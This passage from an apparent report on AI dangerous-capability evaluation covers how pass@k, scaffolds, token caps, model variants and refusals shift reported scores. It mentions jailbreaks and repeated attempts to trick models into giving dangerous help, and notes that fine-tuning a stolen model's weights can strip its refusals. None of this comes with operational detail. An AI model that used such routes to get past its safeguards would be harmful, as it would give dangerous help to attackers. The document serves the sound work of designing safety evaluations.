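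| Model | Five examples | 32 chains of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 83.7% | 90.04% |
| GPT-4 | 86.4% | 87.29% |

GPT-4 leads by 2.7 points when both models get five examples, and Gemini leads by about the same margin when both use 32 chains. The advertised comparison used Gemini's score with 32 chains and GPT-4's score with five examples, which widened Gemini's lead to 3.6 points. Most of Gemini's gain from using 32 chains also depended on the fallback rule. Without that rule, Ultra scored only 85.0% with 32 chains, according to an appendix to *Gemini*. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Gemini led by 0.3 points when both models got four examples.

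xAI provoked a similar argument in February 2025 with its launch charts for Grok 3. For AIME 2025, the chart showed the Grok models' scores on a single answer and, stacked on top, their higher scores after a majority vote among 64 answers. OpenAI's o3-mini-high appeared with a single-answer score only. OpenAI employees objected that the chart left out their model's own 64-answer result, and on single answers o3-mini-high was ahead of Grok 3. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had published similar charts, although those compared OpenAI's models with one another.

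Neither company's safeguards depended on these charts. But if MMLU had been a dangerous-capability test with an indicator score of 88%, Gemini Ultra would have exceeded that score with 32 chains of reasoning and fallen below it with five examples in the prompt.

### How many attempts count as one

The simplest way to measure pass@k is to make k attempts at each task and see whether any succeeds, but the result is noisy. Testers usually use a formula from the 2021 paper in which OpenAI staff introduced HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. They make a larger number of attempts, *n*, count the successes, *c*, and compute

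pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts picked at random from the *n* all failed. With two successes in ten attempts, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. Testers then average the results over all the tasks.

If a model succeeds at a task 10% of the time and its attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts (pass@*k*) is 1 − 0.9^*k*. This is about 72% for 12 attempts and about 96% for 30.

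Pass@k rises less steeply on real sets of tasks than it would if every task were equally hard, because real sets mix easy tasks with ones the model cannot do. If a model has a 10% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, its pass@30 is 96%. If it always solves ten of them and never solves the other 90, its pass@30 is 10%. Pass@1 is 10% in both cases, so evaluators cannot convert it into pass@30 without knowing how the successes are distributed over the tasks.

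OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench show how scores depend on the number of attempts allowed. The test has 262 tasks in which a model must work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% in a single attempt and 99.2% within four, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. If Sol had had the same 55.9% chance at every task, it would have solved about 96% within four independent attempts, leaving about 10 tasks unsolved rather than 82. Its scores are consistent with an 80% chance of success per attempt on about 69% of the tasks and no chance on the rest, although four attempts are too few to distinguish tasks it can never solve from tasks it solves very rarely.

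Astra failed only two tasks in all four attempts, so most of its first-attempt failures were on tasks it completed in a later attempt. Most of Sol's were on tasks that it also failed when it tried again. A single score would hide this difference. OpenAI published two scores, but the comparison table in its announcement lists 88.0%, while the text of its system card leads with 99.2%.

The formula also treats attempts as interchangeable, but a real user can learn from failure. Anthropic tested this on an RNA sequence design task. It gave each model the reports and scores from eight earlier attempts by Claude Mythos Preview, along with more time and a larger token budget, and told the model to improve on them. Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure than when it started from scratch. The extra resources may explain part of the gain, but a series of attempts that build on earlier ones could well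 succeed more often than the same number of independent attempts.

Developers count attempts in several ways:

| Developer and model | Test | Attempts | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | ExploitBench (hacking) | 5 per flaw | Progress pooled across all five |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | SRE-Bench (analysing programs) | 1 and 4 | Pass@1 and pass@4 |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | CyScenarioBench (long attacks), run by the security company Irregular | Several, number not stated | Tasks solved at least once (9 of 10) and average success rate (59%) |
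| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Biology tests | Not stated | One score per test |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | CyBench (hacking) | Not stated | Pass@1 |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 | RNA design and AAV prediction | 8 | Average |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 | Virology Capabilities Test | Several, number not stated | Average |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Hacking exercises | 5 to 30, depending on difficulty | Solved at least once |

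The CyBench entry comes from *Section 3*, hugobowne's online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report. Mythos Preview solved all 35 exercises tested at pass@1, so further attempts could not have raised its score. The Google entry comes from the company's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5. For a task with a 10% success rate per attempt, going from 5 to 30 attempts would raise the chance of at least one pass from 41% to 96%.

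ExploitBench is more lenient than an ordinary pass@5. For each flaw, its graders look for 16 signs of progress towards a working attack. If one attempt shows six of them and another shows a different one, the model gets credit for seven, even though no single attempt showed all seven. One attempt that takes full control earns all 16. Astra's score of 100% therefore doesn't mean it would succeed on the first try every time.

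Hacking tests tend to count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, while biology tests tend to average scores across attempts. This difference makes sense because a hacking test can check automatically whether an attack worked, so a success is rarely a fluke. On a multiple-choice test with four options, however, a model that guessed blindly would have a 97% chance of answering a question correctly at least once in 12 attempts (its pass@12).

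### Which count fits the threat

The right count depends on what the attacker can do after a failure. Someone who wants to break out of a browser can install a copy at home, run the model 50 times and try every exploit it writes. Each failure uses only computing time, no defender notices, and a working exploit is easy to recognise. Pass@k with a large *k* is the right measure of how useful a model is to this attacker. A model that succeeds in 5% of independent attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50. A developer that relies on pass@1 for this kind of work therefore needs a very low indicator score, and even four or five attempts may be too few.

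An intruder in a live network may get only one chance, because a failed step can alert the defenders. If an attack takes five steps and the model gets each right 80% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 33% of the time. Pass@1 fits this case, and pass@k would overstate the danger. Many real attacks combine the two situations, since the attacker can prepare the exploit in private before using it on the target.

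Developers can derive the number of attempts from the threat model. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body, advises developers to specify attackers' skills, tools and resources. A developer that assumed an attacker had a budget of $10,000 and that each attempt cost $20 would get *k* = 500 attempts. Nobody would run every task 500 times, but fewer runs would show which tasks the model solves occasionally and which it has never solved.

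In one set of safeguard tests, OpenAI has an attacker try repeatedly to trick the model into giving dangerous help, and counts the defence as successful only if it holds against all *n* attempts. A model that resisted 99% of independent attempts would withstand 100 in a row only 37% of the time. Assuming a persistent attacker in safeguard tests but allowing only one attempt when testing the dangerous capability itself would be inconsistent.

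Biology is harder to classify. A novice can easily ask a chatbot the same question many times but usually can't tell which answer is right, and testing each one in a laboratory takes time and materials. Using pass@k would assume that the novice can recognise good advice. Pass@1 matches the novice's situation more closely, and a majority vote is closer still if the novice thinks to ask repeatedly and follow the most common answer. OpenAI's threat model also assumes that an attacker would need tailored help at many steps, so one lucky answer would be of little use.

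A well-funded team of specialists can spot errors and test several designs. On the prediction part of Anthropic's RNA task, one of Mythos 5.1's eight attempts beat the best of 57 human participants. Anthropic's higher benchmark requires the *average* attempt to do so. The average is fairer for comparing the model with people, and Anthropic chose its measures partly to match how Dyno Therapeutics had evaluated the human participants. But Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns this kind of team, which might be able to run the model eight times and keep the best result, so the average could understate how much the model would help.

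Reporting cost per success avoids having to choose *k*. If an attempt costs $20 and succeeds 10% of the time, a success costs $200 on average. Irregular estimated that Astra's cost per success across its hacking tests was about a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's, assuming the same price per token. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) takes a related approach to cyber risk, considering how much a model lowers the cost of each step in an attack. A task that the model never solves has no cost per success, so a developer using this measure would also have to report how many tasks the model failed every time.

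## Reasoning effort, tools and scaffolds

A model can answer a virology question in one reply, but developers test its hacking and AI research skills by having it work through a long task as an *agent*. The model runs commands, reads the results and decides what to do next, sometimes over hundreds of steps. This requires a scaffold, whose design can change the score as much as the choice of model does.

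### What happens during an agent run

A language model takes in text and produces more text. It can't run a program by itself, and it remembers nothing from one request to the next. The scaffold makes up for both limits by repeating a cycle:

1. The scaffold sends the model the task, some general instructions and a description of each tool it may use, such as a command line or a web search.
2. The model reasons for as long as its reasoning effort allows. It then writes either a final answer or a *tool call*, which is a request in a fixed format to run a particular command.
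3. The scaffold runs the command, usually on an isolated machine, and adds the output to a record of the run.
4. The scaffold sends the record back to the model and asks for the next step. If the record no longer fits in the model's *context window*, the amount of text it can take in at once, the scaffold shortens it.
5. The run ends when the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on tokens, time, money or steps.

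Each step can lower the model's score. If the scaffold returns only the first part of a long output, the model may not see the error message it needs. If the scaffold expects tool calls in a format the model rarely uses, some commands never run. A missing tool can rule out a whole approach. The ARC Prize Foundation reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that when it let Astra run its own code while playing puzzle games, the model wrote maze solvers, planners and small software libraries for particular games. Without a place to run code, Astra would have had to do the same work by reasoning alone.

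Long runs use many tokens because the model rereads the record of the run so far at every step. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens. After *N* steps the model has read 2,000 × *N*(*N* + 1)/2 tokens, or about 2.5 million after 50 steps and 50 million after 223. A budget 20 times as large therefore allows only about four and a half times as many steps. If a developer counts only the tokens that the model writes, the same budget allows a much longer run, so two companies could both report a limit of 2.5 million tokens but allow runs of very different lengths.

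### Memory and the ARC-AGI-3 scores

ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's test, consists of small puzzle games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules by playing, and it scores higher the fewer actions it needs compared with people.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor initial performance to the official scaffold, or "harness", which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest messages.

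OpenAI's staff kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with *compaction*, which means summarising a record that has grown too long. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. Much of the trouble in the first result was that Sol couldn't remember what it had already done, which someone who saw only that result might have mistaken for an inability to learn from experience.

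OpenAI had an obvious interest in finding a higher score, but ARC Prize found a similar effect when it tested Astra itself. Its standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. Its "provider adapter" harness preserves the hidden reasoning and uses compaction, as OpenAI's own products do. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort:

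| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Rounded cost, standard harness | Rounded cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

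Reasoning effort changes scores by up to 45 points with the standard harness and by about three with the adapter. The difference may be smaller with the adapter partly because its scores are close to 100%, which leaves little room for improvement. Even so, a developer that tested effort levels in only one of these scaffolds would learn little about their effect in the other. More effort also didn't always help. With the standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort. It scored highest and cost least at maximum effort, so lowering the effort would not have saved money.

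OpenAI's next model produced the same split in November 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness and became the first model to score 100% with the adapter, according to ARC Prize's announcement, quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon also scored higher with an adapter, at 97.5% compared with 49.8% without one.

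Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score on the standard harness, at 81.2%. That is 11 points above GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score but 19 points below Astra's adapter score. Astra's lead over Argon also depends on the harness, falling from about 20 points on the standard one to 2.5 with adapters.

The harness alone does not explain the first Astra result, despite The Next Web's headline *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Sol also had its reasoning preserved and its record compacted, but it reached only 38.3% on the public games. A good scaffold lets a model use an ability it already has, and Astra evidently had more of that ability than Sol.

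ARC Prize plans to keep publishing both scores because the standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the adapter measures how well a model performs with the memory features its developer designed for it. The adapter score matters more for safety decisions. Anyone who misuses a model through its developer's own software gets those memory features too, so a test without them would understate what that person could do. The standard harness is fairer for ranking companies' models, although it measures all of them below their best.

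### Three scaffolds on the same tasks

The ARC-AGI-3 results compare two ways of handling memory. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three ways of organising the work. GAIA is a test for general assistants, with questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Starace ran five models on 53 questions from its easiest level and 86 from the next, with three attempts at each question. The scaffolds were:

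- *ReAct*, a single loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools.
- *Planner-actor-rater*, in which one role divides up the task, another carries out the parts, and a third reviews the progress and can ask for revisions.
- *Planner-then-executor*, in which the model first writes a plan without using any tools and then receives the plan in a fresh prompt and carries it out.

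The largest gap appeared on the harder questions, where Claude Opus 4.7 got 56% right with ReAct and 84% with planner-actor-rater. Opus ranked below Gemini 3.1 Pro (about 69%) and GPT-5.5 (about 76%) when all three used ReAct, but above both with planner-actor-rater, where Gemini scored 75% and GPT-5.5 about 78%.

However, the 28-point gap depends on how Starace treats a software fault. Anthropic's web-fetching tool sometimes returned an error code that the test software couldn't read, and the run crashed. The 28-point figure excludes those runs. Counting them as wrong answers cuts the advantage of planner-actor-rater over ReAct to 14 points (95% confidence interval 6 to 22), and Opus then comes last of the three models with either scaffold. Neither treatment is clearly right. Crashes don't measure the model's ability, but these happened when a run fetched a web page, so excluding them may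 also remove some of the harder questions.

The ReAct runs also had different tools. They used a web browser instead of the other two scaffolds' search tool, and they had no text editor. Some of the gap may therefore come from the tools rather than from how the scaffold organised the work. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools but still produced different scores. Gemini got 75% of the harder questions right with planner-actor-rater and 86% with planner-then-executor. But Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model in the study, got only 23% of the easier questions right with planner-then-executor, clearly worse than with either of the other scaffolds.

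Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, because they need less help. This was true of Anthropic's models on the easier questions. Excluding the crashed runs, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for the mid-sized Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so the strongest of the three gained as much from a better scaffold as the weakest. GPT-5.5 varied by only 6 points. The harder questions are probably the better guide, because dangerous-capability tests are meant to be hard for the models tested. However, all the models ran with reasoning turned off, and the gaps might differ with it on.

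A limit on steps can also favour one scaffold over another. On the harder questions, models averaged 22 tool calls per attempt with ReAct and about 6 with planner-then-executor. A limit of 15 calls would probably have cut off many ReAct runs while hardly affecting the others.

Some model rankings may still be reliable despite these results. Starace cites a study by Ndzomga that covered 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. Changing the scaffold made the absolute scores hard to predict, but the models' order stayed stable. That would be of some help to a customer choosing between models, but not to a developer with an indicator score, which is an absolute number.

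### A scaffold that changed the question

Gringras, whose results on answer formats appear above, found much smaller effects in the main part of the same study. Six models answered safety questions directly and through three scaffolds, giving 60,112 scored responses. ReAct and a multi-agent scaffold each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had decided in advance to count as no real difference. The choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in results, while the choice of test explained 15.1%.

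The exception was a *map-reduce* scaffold, which splits a question into parts, has separate copies of the model work on them and then combines their answers. It lowered the average score by 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1). When the scaffold split multiple-choice questions, it usually left out the answer options, so the copies were unintentionally given open questions. The final step received the options again and had to convert the open answers into a choice. In a smaller follow-up experiment, Gringras gave three copies the whole question each and combined their answers. The totals barely changed, with 772 of 1,100 multiple-choice answers safe or correct both with and without the scaffold, while the count for open questions went from 843 to 837. This suggests that the scores fell because the question was split, not because several copies were used.

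The average also hides large effects in opposite directions. On the test of whether a model resists agreeing with the user, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. As with answer formats, no fixed correction would work for every model.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. GAIA questions require the model to find information, so how it plans, searches and recovers from errors matters a great deal. Most of the safety questions need no tools, and a model that can answer directly gains little from a loop built for tool use. Hacking and AI research tests are much closer to GAIA, so the small average effects that Gringras found for ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold give little reason to expect small effects on those tests.

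### How scores grow with the token budget

Even with a good scaffold, a run has to stop at some limit. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, varied that limit from small compute budgets to very large ones and measured the share of tasks that models solved. Most of the results below come from AISI's *More compute, more capability*. The figures for the cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an attack takes many steps, come from *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026.

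| Test | Change in budget per task | Effect | Levelled off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's narrow cyber tasks | 2.5 million to 50 million tokens | Length of task that the best models can do rises from about 2 hours to 14 | No; the latest models score higher still above 100 million |
| AISI's cyber ranges | 10 million to 100 million | Gains of up to 59% | No |
| Software engineering (Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-Bench Pro) | 1 million to 10 million | Gain of about 25% | Not on Terminal-Bench, even at ten times the budget that public evaluations typically report |
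| Humanity's Last Exam (mathematics and academic questions) | 1 million to 5 million | Gain of about 22% | Not stated |
| HealthBench (healthcare) | Up to the usual budget | Little gain from more | Yes, for every model |

The lengths in the first row are *time horizons*. A model with a two-hour horizon has an 80% chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person two hours. By this measure, the same models look seven times as capable with the larger budget.

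Long tasks need more tokens, which explains much of this growth. AISI looked for the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 78 cyber tasks and each of 211 software tasks from METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a job that a person could do in a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A cap of 2.5 million tokens therefore stops the longest tasks first, whatever the model's ability. One of AISI's cyber ranges would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a cap below 30 million tokens. A developer using a cap of 10 million would have reported that no model could complete it.

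AISI used the 2.5-million-token cap for its main estimates of progress because, without it, the best models solved so many of the narrow tasks that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon. The cap made the models comparable by limiting them all, and AISI acknowledges that both the cap and its simple scaffold understate what models can do. The resulting estimates are sensible for tracking progress from year to year but would be a poor basis for deciding that a model is safe.

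The token cap distorts the measured trend in capabilities as well as their level. AISI and Irregular found that newer models kept improving as budgets grew, while older ones gained less. Among models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A developer that keeps the same budget for each new model will therefore tend to underestimate how much each one improves on the last. On MirrorCode, Epoch AI's test of rebuilding existing software from scratch, one recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not.

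AISI suggests that more tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and that they may help less when feedback is slow or unreliable. Question-and-answer biology tests are probably more like HealthBench than the cyber ranges in this respect, so a token cap is likely to matter less for them.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* is more sceptical of extra computing power in general, arguing that returns diminish and that performance levels off beyond a certain number of tokens. AISI's results are compatible with diminishing returns. Scores on the cyber ranges rise by a roughly constant amount each time the token budget is multiplied by ten, so each additional token adds less than the one before. But those scores hadn't levelled off at 100 million tokens, and a developer needs to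 know whether scores have levelled off on its own tests before it relies on a low result.

### Why a rising score can't rule out a capability

An agent can fail a task by submitting a wrong answer or giving up, which is evidence that it can't do the task, at least on that attempt. It can also run out of budget while still working, in which case nobody knows how the run would have ended. Statisticians call such an observation *censored*, and AISI allows for this when it estimates time horizons. Many benchmarks record censored runs as failures too.

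Suppose a developer runs 100 hacking tasks with a limit of 10 million tokens each. The model solves 40, gives a wrong answer on 15 and runs out of tokens on the other 45. The reported score is 40%, but with unlimited tokens it could be from 40% to 85%. If the indicator score is 50%, the test hasn't shown that the model is below it.

A rising curve is the same warning sign even when the developer hasn't counted the unfinished runs. For example, a model might score 20% with 1 million tokens, 30% with 10 million and 40% with 100 million. If the pattern continued, it would score 50% with a billion. At $1 per million tokens, that would cost up to $1,000 per task, which a criminal group might pay for one valuable break-in. But the score might also level off at 42%. The developer can't tell from these three results which would happen, so the test is inconclusive.

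It is much easier to show that a model has a capability than to show that it lacks one. If a model completes a task once, under any budget, and the developer has ruled out cheating, it can do the task. OpenAI could conclude from Astra's test results that the model had reached the Critical level. A finding that it had not reached that level would have depended on how much better the model might have done with more tokens or a better scaffold.

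Even a curve that has levelled off is evidence about only one scaffold. In the ARC-AGI-3 tests, Astra's low-effort run scored 17.5% on the standard harness and 98% with the adapter, although the standard run cost nearly twice as much. When a scaffold loses the model's reasoning, spending more can't always make up for the loss. A developer therefore needs to try at least one other scaffold before treating a plateau as the model's limit. Starace points out that doing this across a benchmark costs little and shows whether the result is fragile.

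A company also has to compare scaffolds again for each new model. OpenAI's safety framework calls for the best scaffolds available, and Google's for appropriate ones, but the GAIA results show that there may be no single best scaffold. Planner-actor-rater worked best for Opus on the harder questions, and planner-then-executor for Gemini. A scaffold that a company tuned for its last model could limit the next one's performance.

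A developer also cannot test every model with unlimited tokens. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether more computing power still lets a model complete harder tasks, and it is developing ways to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. Until such predictions are reliable, a developer can base the token limit, like the number of attempts, on the attacker's budget in its threat model. It would have to raise that limit over time, because the same money buys longer runs as token prices fall.

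## The model variant tested and the effort spent on it

After choosing a test, a scaffold and a token limit, a developer still has to decide which version of its model to run and how much work to put into getting good results from it.

### Versions of one model

A developer saves *snapshots* of a model, also called checkpoints, during training. Late in training, it teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests, and before release it may add *classifiers*, separate programs that screen requests and answers. Testers can run the model at any of these stages or make another variant by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on a small set of examples.

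| Variant | How it differs from what customers use | How its score can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Early snapshot | Training hasn't finished | The final model may be more capable |
| Released product | No difference | Refusals and classifiers lower the score |
| Released model without classifiers | The model still refuses some requests itself | Refusals lower the score |
| Helpful-only model | The model hardly ever refuses | Separate training may leave it weaker or stronger than the released model |
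| Model fine-tuned for the task | The model has practised the skill being tested | It may do better than anything an outsider could get from the released product |

Thorough testing takes time, so a developer that wants results before launch may have to start with a snapshot taken before training ends. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives results from the final snapshots unless otherwise noted.

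Google runs a full assessment before a new model's first external release, though it may skip this for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. For later versions, its staff first check whether capabilities have risen materially, partly by looking at general benchmarks. They repeat the full assessment only if the increase could undermine their earlier reasons for accepting the risk. They compare each version with the last fully assessed one, so a series of small improvements should eventually trigger a new assessment. But general benchmarks could miss a gain in a narrow skill such as virology.

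Snapshots also complicate comparisons with older models. OpenAI warns that the older models' scores it lists beside Astra's may come from later versions than the ones it tested when those models launched.

### When a refusal looks like inability

Suppose a model could correctly answer 90 of 100 questions about weapons but refuses to answer 50 of the 100. If it gets 45 of the other 50 right and the tester marks refusals as wrong, it scores 45%. Someone who finds a way around the refusals, known as a *jailbreak*, would have a model that can answer 90%.

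OpenAI graded Astra's refusals both ways on its four tests for the High biological threshold, which makes it possible to work out how well Astra did on the questions it actually answered:

| Test | Refusals count as failures | Answered questions only | Refusals count as successes | Indicator score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA, open questions | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% | 54% |
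| Hands-on laboratory knowledge | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Troubleshooting of unpublished protocols | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

On the test of hands-on knowledge, Astra answered 38 questions correctly and 6 incorrectly, and refused 16. Whether it reached the indicator score depends on how the refusals are graded. Astra would have needed to get 10 of the 16 right, which seems likely for a model that answered 38 of the other 44 correctly. But the refused questions may have been harder, since a model trained to withhold dangerous details will tend to refuse the more specialised questions.

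Counting refusals as successes is cautious, but it becomes less informative as safety training improves. A model that refused everything would score 100%. OpenAI had a mild form of this problem with Astra, which refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests. The company attributes most of the large jumps in Astra's scores to safety training rather than new ability.

A helpful-only model avoids the problem, and OpenAI used one for its tests of the Critical biological threshold. It made little difference. On the test of predicting how bat coronaviruses enter cells, the helpful-only model scored 0.45 and the ordinary Astra 0.42, both below the indicator score of 0.75. The helpful-only model also did slightly better at predicting how a virus that infects bacteria would evolve. On a test of how mutations change a human protein called SHP2, it did worse, scoring 0.35 compared with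 0.40. Evidently, refusals did not keep Astra below the indicator scores on these tests. Because a helpful-only model can score lower, as it did on the SHP2 test, testers should run both variants and keep the higher score, which OpenAI did on that test.

Classifiers can lower scores even on harmless tasks. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable has stricter safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points out that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench in Anthropic's own table, because cybersecurity safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking. According to paddo, a classifier on the earlier Fable 5 passed the hardest tasks to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8. A tester who didn't know this would have recorded some of Opus's results as Fable's.

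### The case for testing before and after safeguards

In early 2025, AI companies rarely published dangerous-capability results both with and without safeguards. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organisation FAR.AI, reviewed the model reports of the time. OpenAI had published both kinds of result for its o1 model. Anthropic had tested a "low-refusal" version of Claude without defining the term, and Google had reported results for Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards in place. Meta had described some hacking tests of its Llama models as "without guardrails", but the models still refused some requests.

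Bowen and colleagues want both results because each informs a different decision. If a model lacks dangerous knowledge, publishing its weights may be safe even if it never refuses. If it has the knowledge and reliably refuses to share it, the developer may be able to offer it as an online service but has to guard the weights, because a thief could train the refusals away. A model that has the knowledge and shares it freely needs better safeguards before any kind of release.

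They demonstrated this on four models. They had no access to versions without refusals, so they measured knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which the released models almost never refused. To measure compliance, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open requests and kept the 39 that a safety classifier labelled unsafe. An automated grader then judged whether each model had complied.

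| Model | Accuracy on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 45% | 10–15% |

Neither accuracy scores nor compliance rates alone would have distinguished o1 from both GPT-4o and Gemini. GPT-4o was about as accurate as o1 but complied with about 20 of the 39 dangerous requests, while o1 complied with no more than about six. Gemini's compliance rate was similar to o1's, but it showed much less knowledge of chemistry.

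The demonstration used limits of 60% for accuracy and 20% for compliance. GPT-4o failed on both, and o1 failed only on accuracy. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) call these limits arbitrary and purely illustrative in a later summary, *Mind the Mitigation Gap*. With an accuracy limit of 80%, which the paper also considers, none of the four models would have counted as dangerously knowledgeable. All four are now obsolete, so their scores matter only as an example of the method.

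Bowen and colleagues argue that measuring both a model's knowledge and its refusals helps developers plan, even when one result seems enough to rule out harm. A developer might see little need to test refusals in a model that can't help with a weapon, but weak refusals could become a problem in its successor. When a model's refusals do hold, the developer can still use a measure of its hidden knowledge to judge how bad a jailbreak would be.

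Capability thresholds provide a stronger reason to test without safeguards, because the test is meant to determine whether the model needs strong safeguards. If the developer leaves refusals in place and scores them as failed answers, it relies on a safeguard to show that the model doesn't need one. The model might then stay below the threshold, and the developer's framework wouldn't require it to check whether those refusals could withstand a determined attacker.

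Making a helpful-only model carries its own risk, because anyone who stole it would not need to remove any safeguards. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend tightly restricting who can use such models.

### What the three developers do now

Model reports have since moved towards what the FAR.AI paper recommended, but unevenly. For Astra alone, OpenAI tested the refusing model for the High biological threshold and a helpful-only model for the Critical one, and took its results on browser flaws from the version with special access for defensive security work.

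Anthropic's arrangement is harder to follow because its system card describes Mythos 5.1 as having "no safeguards" in one place and "more permissive safeguards" than Fable in another. The second description fits the results better, since Mythos refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models did. So Mythos is the model with fewer external restrictions, and the helpful-only version is a separate variant. Anthropic used Mythos for the risk evaluations under its Responsible Scaling Policy, so a reader who assumed that Mythos never refuses could read too much into a low score.

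Anthropic does use the helpful-only version for some tests, including one that measures whether a model can run an online influence campaign by itself. The helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appears saturated and the people being influenced were simulated. For the earlier Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported results for both versions, as Bowen and colleagues had wanted. The helpful-only model fell well short of running a campaign on its own, and the fully trained model refused to try. Anthropic also gives outside testers different versions of its models, some with training against harmful behaviour and some without.

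Google promises to assess what a model could do "without appropriate mitigations", and it counts safety fine-tuning among its mitigations. This implies that Google should test a version without refusal training, but its description of the assessment doesn't mention one. Google has at least one variant with looser restrictions. *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary by the analyst firm Futurum Group, mentions Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, which Google offers only to vetted defenders. This doesn't establish whether Google uses such a variant in its own threshold tests.

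### Elicitation effort as a quantity

Removing refusals is only one part of elicitation. Developers can also spend more or less on the rest of it, and they could report most of that spending in numbers:

- *Staff time:* the hours that engineers spend reading records of failed runs, finding the cause and repairing the prompt or scaffold.
- *Computation:* the processing used for test runs, including trial runs that never appear in the results.
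- *Fine-tuning:* the number of training examples and the computation spent learning from them.
- *Prompt search:* the number of different instructions the testers try.

More testing effort can raise a model's score without making the result more accurate. Suppose testers try 50 prompts on the same 100 questions and report the best score. If the model's true accuracy is 40% with every prompt, the best of 50 independent results would be about 51% by luck alone. Testers can avoid this by choosing the prompt on practice questions and using it once on the real ones.

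Fine-tuning can change what a model is willing to do as well as how well it does it. Bowen and colleagues found, in an appendix, that fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3 models greatly reduced refusals without lowering accuracy on the chemistry questions. An attacker who holds a model's weights could do the same. A developer that leaves fine-tuning out of its tests is assuming that no attacker will get the weights or find another way to retrain the model.

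Developers have most reason to spend time and money on elicitation when a result falls just short of the indicator score. If the indicator score is 50% and a model scores 42%, a modest improvement in elicitation could change the decision. If the model scores 5%, a better prompt is unlikely to raise the score to 50%, and the developer can reasonably stop there.

### Matching the adversary

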